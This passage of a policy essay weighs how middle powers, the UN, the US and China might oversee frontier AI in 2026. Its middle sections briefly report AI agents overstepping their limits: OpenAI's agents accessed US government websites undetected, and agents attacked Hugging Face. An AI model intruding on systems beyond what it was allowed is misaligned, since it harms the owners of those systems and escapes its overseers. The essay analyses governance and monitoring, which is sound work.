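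On 23 November 2026 Barbados hosted the summit in Bridgetown, where Guterres made his request for a framework within a year. Much of the discussion was about access to AI. Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use it on its own terms, according to Xinhua. Participants wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, particularly in the Global South, as well as money and computing power.

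The sponsors of any norm on frontier AI need these countries, even if someone worried mainly about loss of control might see this as a different subject. In total, about two dozen states have signed the September call or the Paris Declaration, while a third of the world's states would be 65. The International Monetary Fund counts only about 40 advanced economies, some of which are not UN members, so Leicht's middle powers could not reach 65 even if all of them joined.

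The Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process is already nearly large enough, with 57 member countries as of October 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community*, 2025). Members have to do very little, which probably helps explain the group's size.

Patrick suggests choosing members for small coalitions by whether they are relevant to the problem, ready to commit, able to contribute resources and respected in their own regions. Most poor countries would have few resources to offer an AI inspectorate. For regional standing, though, Kenya and South Africa could be more valuable than another Nordic member, because they can persuade governments that would ignore a country like Finland.

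Those governments will want something in return. The September signatories said that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI, but they committed no money to that goal. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol once there was a fund to help them comply, and access to computing power could be a similar incentive here.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain did not sign the September call. That same week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reported.

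The G20's great advantage over the groups that met in Finland's name or in Paris is that both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, so either country can block a text, and it has no permanent staff to carry one out. Patrick describes one way around the consensus rule. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and pressed the other members not to adopt a declaration, but they adopted one anyway. Proceeding without the United States was a good response to a boycott, but it would be a poor way to oversee American developers, because the US government would have to enforce the rules.

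A smaller agreement with Norway gives some idea of Britain's approach. On 12 November, Britain's AI minister and Norway's digital minister signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The British testing institute and its Norwegian counterpart will share methods and knowledge of advanced systems, and the two governments will look for ways to strengthen cooperation in existing forums. The statement creates no legal obligations and proposes no new institution.

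| Initiative | Backers | Existing bodies it would use | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | UN mechanisms and regional organisations | Possibly an institution for standards, verification and emergency meetings |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | National authorities, the testing institutes and cybersecurity channels | A public repository of findings, and perhaps a mechanism for incidents |
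| Bridgetown Call to Action | Participants in the Barbados summit | Governments, lenders and foundations, as funders | More AI capacity in the Global South; participants also proposed regional pools of chips |
| Britain's G20 plan | Britain | The G20 | A global agreement, with no institution named |

None of the four includes a penalty for staying out, so a country that ignores all of them keeps its trade, its access to models and its seat at the next summit.

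### What the June cut-off revealed

Middle powers could try to create such a penalty themselves, but in June 2026 they learned how vulnerable they are to one. Less than two weeks after Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign users, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026). The order barred foreign nationals, and because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, it suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, until Washington lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

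Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said the government was managing releases carefully so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack (The National, 2026). The worry is reasonable, since the model can break into most operating systems. But the friends and partners had no say in the decision, and those that had been using the model to find security flaws in their own software also lost access to it.

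How much this matters depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy sets out four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models stay ahead of open or cheap ones. The scenarios are called Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progresses quickly and the best American models are far ahead of open ones. Developers learn to stop others copying their models, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and security agencies restrict the best systems. Allied governments might get some access, but the public would get much less. If the gap is small, a country that loses access to an American model can switch to an open one fairly easily, so a threat to cut it off is weak. A small gap would also make oversight harder, because dangerous abilities would spread to developers that no small group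 of governments could supervise.

### What middle powers have to bargain with

**Chip-making equipment** is middle powers' strongest asset. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Brookings also lists German and other European optics, Japanese materials and South Korean memory as things American companies can't easily replace. Winter-Levy thinks such a position is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

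Middle powers may struggle to use their supplies to the chip industry as leverage. American export rules already cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, and chips that developers have already installed would keep working if supplies were cut off. Brookings argues against using these supplies to apply pressure, since that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The United States could respond by putting licence conditions on advanced chips, or use its security alliances to discourage countries from taking part. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners not to join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American ones.

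It is easier to discourage a government from doing something than to make it do something it dislikes. Washington may hesitate to cut off the Netherlands even if the Dutch never threaten anyone. But to persuade the United States to admit inspectors, the Dutch would have to make an explicit threat and be willing to lose a great deal of business by carrying it out.

**Markets** are easier to use, because governments regulate products all the time. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but warns that a country with rules and no technology of its own is still dependent. In July the European Commission opened a tender for AI computing centres with up to €10 billion of public money, in a year when five American companies may spend more than $700 billion. Japan's Noetra project, which is building models for robots and industry,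 plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still put pressure on it.

**Talent** is hard for a government to use, because researchers choose where to work, and Winter-Levy notes that the United States and China have a large share of the best. Some researchers may still be sympathetic to middle powers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an advocate just back from California told a meeting in Ottawa in June that people at several frontier companies wanted middle powers to act, because they did not trust the American government to do so. Sympathetic employees could report evidence through the whistleblower channels promised in Paris, but those channels would not protect an engineer in San Francisco from being fired.

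Norway, Canada and the Gulf states have energy that AI developers need. A developer can build its next data centre elsewhere if a host country asks too much, but it can't move one it has already built. The host country also has legal authority over the data centre, so it could admit inspectors without a treaty. But as long as the chips inside need American export licences, it would probably ask the US government first.

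**Testing expertise** is the least threatening of these assets and perhaps the most practical. A developer gains when a respected institute confirms that a model is safe enough for a foreign hospital or ministry to buy. Britain already has such an institute, and other countries can build their own for far less than the price of a frontier model. These institutes give middle powers some influence over how companies measure risk, as long as companies continue to give them access to their models.

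Advice on how to use these assets differs. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches, including specialising in one part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the superpowers. Forethought proposes that liberal democracies help the United States develop the most powerful AI before China does, in return for continued access. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) think middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

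Each of these may be sensible economic policy, but some of them make it harder to build a norm. A country that has bargained for access to American models will hesitate to ask other states to restrict those models, and it has even more to lose from another cut-off if it has rebuilt its hospitals and ministries around them.

The columnist Gideon Rachman is skeptical of the middle powers' efforts. His article *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published days after the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen, argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. An adviser at the Ottawa meeting said that if Canada's prime minister demanded a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to form a coalition, but Rachman would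 presumably doubt that several dependent countries are much stronger than one.

Rachman argues well against expecting middle powers to force anything on the United States or China, but his argument is less convincing against norm-building, which does not always need force. In 1958 Ireland had no nuclear weapons, no uranium and nothing that either superpower needed. It took a well-framed proposal to a forum where no country could veto it, and brought it back every year until the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to want it.

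## What the United States and China accept, and what can be done without them

Ireland's resolutions on nuclear weapons led to a treaty only after the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted one. The US government rejects international oversight of frontier AI outright. China's government supports it, but mostly in forums that can't require anything of Chinese laboratories.

### What the United States rejects

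On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. A year earlier, Kratsios had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

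American actions at the UN have changed more than these speeches suggest. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. The resolution creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue also passed without a vote, in August 2025, when Trump was in office. But in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, two of whom are American. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

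The administration is willing to work with other countries on AI if they don't supervise American companies. It leads Pax Silica, a group of partners in the AI supply chain. At the group's summit in June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The administration evidently accepts restrictions that it imposes itself, since that same month it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own.

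AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, according to a UN figure cited by the Center on International Cooperation. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes the administration and its allies as isolated in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. But Russia, like the United States, opposes supranational control. It told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that talks between governments should proceed only by consensus, according to a Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

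### The White House pledge

The administration's alternative is a two-page pledge that Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
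2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The pledge covers the right things. It applies during training, which the EU's AI Act largely leaves out, and it mentions the kind of accident that led to the Hugging Face attack. But it is weak because the reports go no further than the companies' own boards. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but Görgen points out that it had no defined members, timetable or powers. The signatories allowed that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over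 time. Duball describes the pledge as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Three of the companies also want to write common rules themselves. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its jobs would include defining how companies report incidents, though Görgen objects that they were slow to disclose their own.

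A more basic objection is that companies can miss incidents altogether. In late September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. If a company's internal controls miss an incident, the board's committee receives no report of it.

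### What China supports

China has asked for an international institution, at least on paper. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussing one "within the United Nations framework". In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025)). 尚 and 谭 report that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Council that month for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. In May 2026 Fu told a group of states interested in helping poorer countries use AI that governance has to keep pace with the times (Fu, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2026)).

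The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. That condition is important because China has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly, and neither of the UN's AI bodies can inspect anything. China therefore gives up very little by supporting them.

China also wants any AI agreement to end American limits on its access to chips. In 2023 its ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold back others' technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. Xi Jinping's main requests in Washington this September included looser chip controls (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China would therefore probably resist a scheme like Belfield's, which punishes non-compliance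 by withholding chips, even if the UN ran it.

The Chinese government regulates AI at home more actively than the US federal government does. Companies have to register public chatbots with a regulator, and on 14 September officials released version 3.0 of a national safety framework with an updated classification of risks (Zhang 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). This regulation makes it easier to imagine Chinese officials checking Chinese developers against a common standard, but it isn't evidence that they would let foreigners watch. Zhang also reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were due to brief the Security Council, but Xinhua's account of the meeting names only Bengio and three heads of American companies as briefers.

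### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries founded it in Shanghai a year later. They include Brazil, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, but no major Western democracy. Roytburg writes that China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in charge of it. Nothing in its announced aims would let it bind a government or inspect a developer.

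This is an odd result for a country that wanted an institution inside the UN, though such an institution would have needed American money or at least American tolerance. The new organisation could complement the UN or compete with it, depending on what it does. If it trains officials and shares models, it will do work for which the UN has little money. If it writes its own tests for dangerous capabilities, developers and poorer governments could face two sets of standards, one from Shanghai and one from the existing testing network.

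Its members don't seem to think they have chosen a side. In September, President Lula of Brazil complained to the General Assembly that technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Pakistan warned in the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Both governments want access, and they apparently see each forum as another chance to get it.

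The organisation has one advantage over any coalition of middle powers, because one of its members, China, is home to frontier developers. If China let the organisation test Chinese models before release, it would have better access than any other international body. Allowing those tests would also show Chinese support for oversight much more convincingly than further speeches at the United Nations.

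### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting.

The Trump administration restarted talks with China on AI in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. A few hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI development should always stay under human control.

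The two governments published the written result over the next two days. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant passages, which are nearly identical. They set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Four days after the American text appeared, Trump played the agreement down, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

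Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said on television afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

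Those are two different rules. A drone that picks and attacks a target by itself would break the first but might well be allowed under the second, because one drone strike is hardly a major military action. The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), so nobody can look up which rule the presidents meant. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

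| Date | What they agreed | Where it is recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts | Any way to check |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' written accounts | An agenda |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts | A definition of an incident, a deadline and a contact point |
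| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview | A text, and a meaning for "major" |

None of this limits how a company trains or tests a model. The military promises apply to armed forces, and the channel is useful only once something has gone wrong. Rachman wrote in The Straits Times that the Shenzhen summit produced no significant agreement, which is roughly true of frontier oversight.

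The incident channel could still matter. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese ministry, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating an accident as an attack. But the caller has to know what to report, and someone has to answer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 on some of the events that required an immediate warning, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The United States and China already have a military telephone link, but China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

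### Whether a two-country deal helps anyone else

A bilateral deal can become the core of a wider one. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva, where states without nuclear weapons strengthened the promises of peaceful nuclear technology and added an obligation to negotiate on disarmament. The IAEA already existed and could do the inspections. American, British and Soviet negotiators had finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks in 1963 and opened it to all countries, and more than 100 signed within months.

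Other deals were made only between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed weapons that threatened European cities, but most European governments were not parties to it. When the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating the treaty, those governments had no say in the decision and no treaty of their own to replace it.

Washington and Beijing could publish a definition of an AI incident and invite others to use it, building on the OECD's reporting format and the UN's directory of cyber contacts. Or they could keep their AI channel to themselves, which would leave Australia no better off than it was in June. Either outcome is possible, which is a decent argument for keeping existing bodies in working order even while the superpowers ignore them. The 1967 drafts would have been much less useful without a conference to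 improve them and an agency to enforce them.

The superpowers agreed on the nuclear treaty partly because it restrained everyone else. The United States and China might accept AI rules for the same reason, perhaps starting with the ban on AI-designed biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Council, which would hinder terrorists much more than either government. But a rule against spreading dangerous models would restrict Chinese developers more than American ones, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. And if the two governments agreed to keep the strongest models for themselves, Brazil and Pakistan would face the denial of technology they have been complaining about.

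### What a coalition can do without either of them

Suppose the governments behind the September call, the EU and a few others decide not to wait. They can do quite a lot.

They can set conditions for selling in their markets, as the EU does. Each signatory of the White House pledge has promised that an outside auditor will assess its controls, so a coalition could require the auditor's report from any company that wants to sell a frontier model to its members' hospitals, banks and ministries. A company could refuse on grounds of secrecy, but it could hardly claim that no such report exists. Because the reports would cover training as well as finished products, requiring them is one of the few ways for outsiders to learn about a laboratory's internal work. The requirement would also annoy the US government, and companies might respond by asking their auditors to put less in writing.

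Countries other than the United States and China can test models after release. In September President Macron called for countries to be able to audit AI systems without relying on a handful of private actors. An institute testing a closed model buys access like any other customer and sees only the answers, and the company can close its account. If the model is open, meaning anyone can download it, the institute can also study how it works inside and run as many tests as it can pay for. Because many Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, a coalition can examine those Chinese models more thoroughly. But nobody can recall an open model, so an institute that finds something dangerous in one can only warn people.

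Restricting open models also has a drawback. Roytburg reports that when Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to fight off OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked its staff, who turned to an open Chinese model instead. A coalition that kept such models out of its markets might leave some of its own defenders without a tool they need.

Sharing incident data may bring the most benefit for the effort. It doesn't depend on the developer, because the victims are often in the coalition and have their own records. Transluce found intrusions that OpenAI had missed. If members pooled logs from attacked systems, a team in Canberra could recognise an agent that had already attacked a server in Nairobi, and could warn the next country without waiting for the developer to report it.

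Finally, they can prepare a treaty. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the American position could change back. At the UN, the United States went from sponsoring resolutions to voting against a panel of scientists in under two years. A serious accident could also change minds quickly, as Chernobyl did, and governments would then want a text to start from. Coalition members could write definitions, agree on test methods, and practise inspections in data centres on their own territory. Some of this work would be wasted if nobody joined, but doing it in advance would be easier than inventing it all in a crisis.

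### What stays out of reach

A coalition of this kind can't inspect an unreleased model in San Francisco or Hangzhou without permission. It can't see what a laboratory does with a model it uses only for its own research. Nor can it limit a training run in the United States or China, or stop one that has gone wrong. Even acting together, the signatories of the September call could not have ordered a worldwide shutdown like the June one that Rasser describes.

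Other countries could limit training at home, but that would mostly restrain companies such as Mistral and Cohere, which are not at the frontier. The ozone treaty could put pressure on countries outside it because they needed to trade with its members. That pressure would be harder to apply with frontier AI, because the members would need products made in the United States and China.

The United States and China both belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and admit its inspectors to their chemical plants, so neither objects to inspections as such. But when Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, it let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. Congress is unlikely to approve an AI treaty on stricter terms.

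### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has operated for more than two decades without the United States or China as members. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Governments adopted its founding treaty in Rome in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with both countries voting against. The court opened in 2002 and has about 120 member states.

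The United States has worked against the International Criminal Court (ICC) as well as declining to join it. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans held by the court. American diplomats persuaded around 100 governments to promise not to hand Americans over to it, and the United States cut military aid to some that refused. In 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges. The Associated Press reported that the prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself. The ICC later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative. An AI inspectorate would have to consider the risk of similar treatment before it started work, because it would be examining American companies and might depend on their cloud services.

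The court has still convicted militia leaders from Congo, Uganda, Mali and Sudan, and in March 2025 the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte. It has been much less able to reach people whom powerful states protect. It issued warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024, but has neither in custody. Putin skipped a 2023 summit in South Africa, which is a member of the court, but Mongolia, also a member, did not arrest him when he visited a year later.

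The court can try a crime committed on a member's territory even if the accused comes from a country that never joined. An AI body with the same rule could investigate the Medicare breach, because the damaged system was in Australia, but would have no jurisdiction over the training of the model that caused it. The United States has objected most to this rule, so a coalition should expect the strongest retaliation over the power that makes the body useful.

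The comparison understates the difficulty for an AI body, which would have less time to act. A court can wait 20 years for a suspect to lose power or travel to a country that will arrest them, but inspectors who get access to a frontier model even one year late will be examining a model its developer has already replaced.

The great powers have at times let the International Criminal Court act when it suited them. In 2005 the United States and China, neither of which had joined the court, abstained in the Security Council, which allowed the council to refer the atrocities in Darfur to it. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a similar referral for Syria. Washington or Beijing might treat a new AI body just as selectively, welcoming investigations of other countries' developers but not its own.

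### A seat and a veto, or neither

Existing bodies usually give the United States and China a seat, and often a way to block decisions. Either country can veto a Security Council resolution or hold up a G20 text. Other members can then speak only for themselves, as Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece did in a joint statement on AI and security on 31 December 2025 (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

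The General Assembly, by contrast, appointed the scientific panel over American opposition, by 117 votes to 2. But the panel can't require anything of an American company, so the defeat had little effect on the United States. Among the bodies that now deal with AI, those that can outvote the United States have no power over its developers. The IAEA has both majority voting on its board and real inspectors, but its members agreed to that when the inspections fell mainly on other countries.

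A new institution can start without the United States or China and leave the veto out of its charter, but it will then have little authority beyond its members' markets and territory. If it later wants either country to join, it will have to make concessions. Canada and France did so with the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined only after they had changed its purpose. A frontier state would probably ask an AI inspectorate for a veto, for inspections to be done by its own inspectors, or for an exemption for anything it called military.

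Founders could prepare for that negotiation by deciding early which terms they will not give up. They could let the United States and China send observers from the start, so that officials see how inspections work and how inspectors handle secrets. They could also offer to recognise a national regulator's tests, as aviation authorities do, if the regulator lets foreigners check its methods. Exempting unreleased models is the one concession that would defeat the purpose, since the coalition can already test released models without permission.
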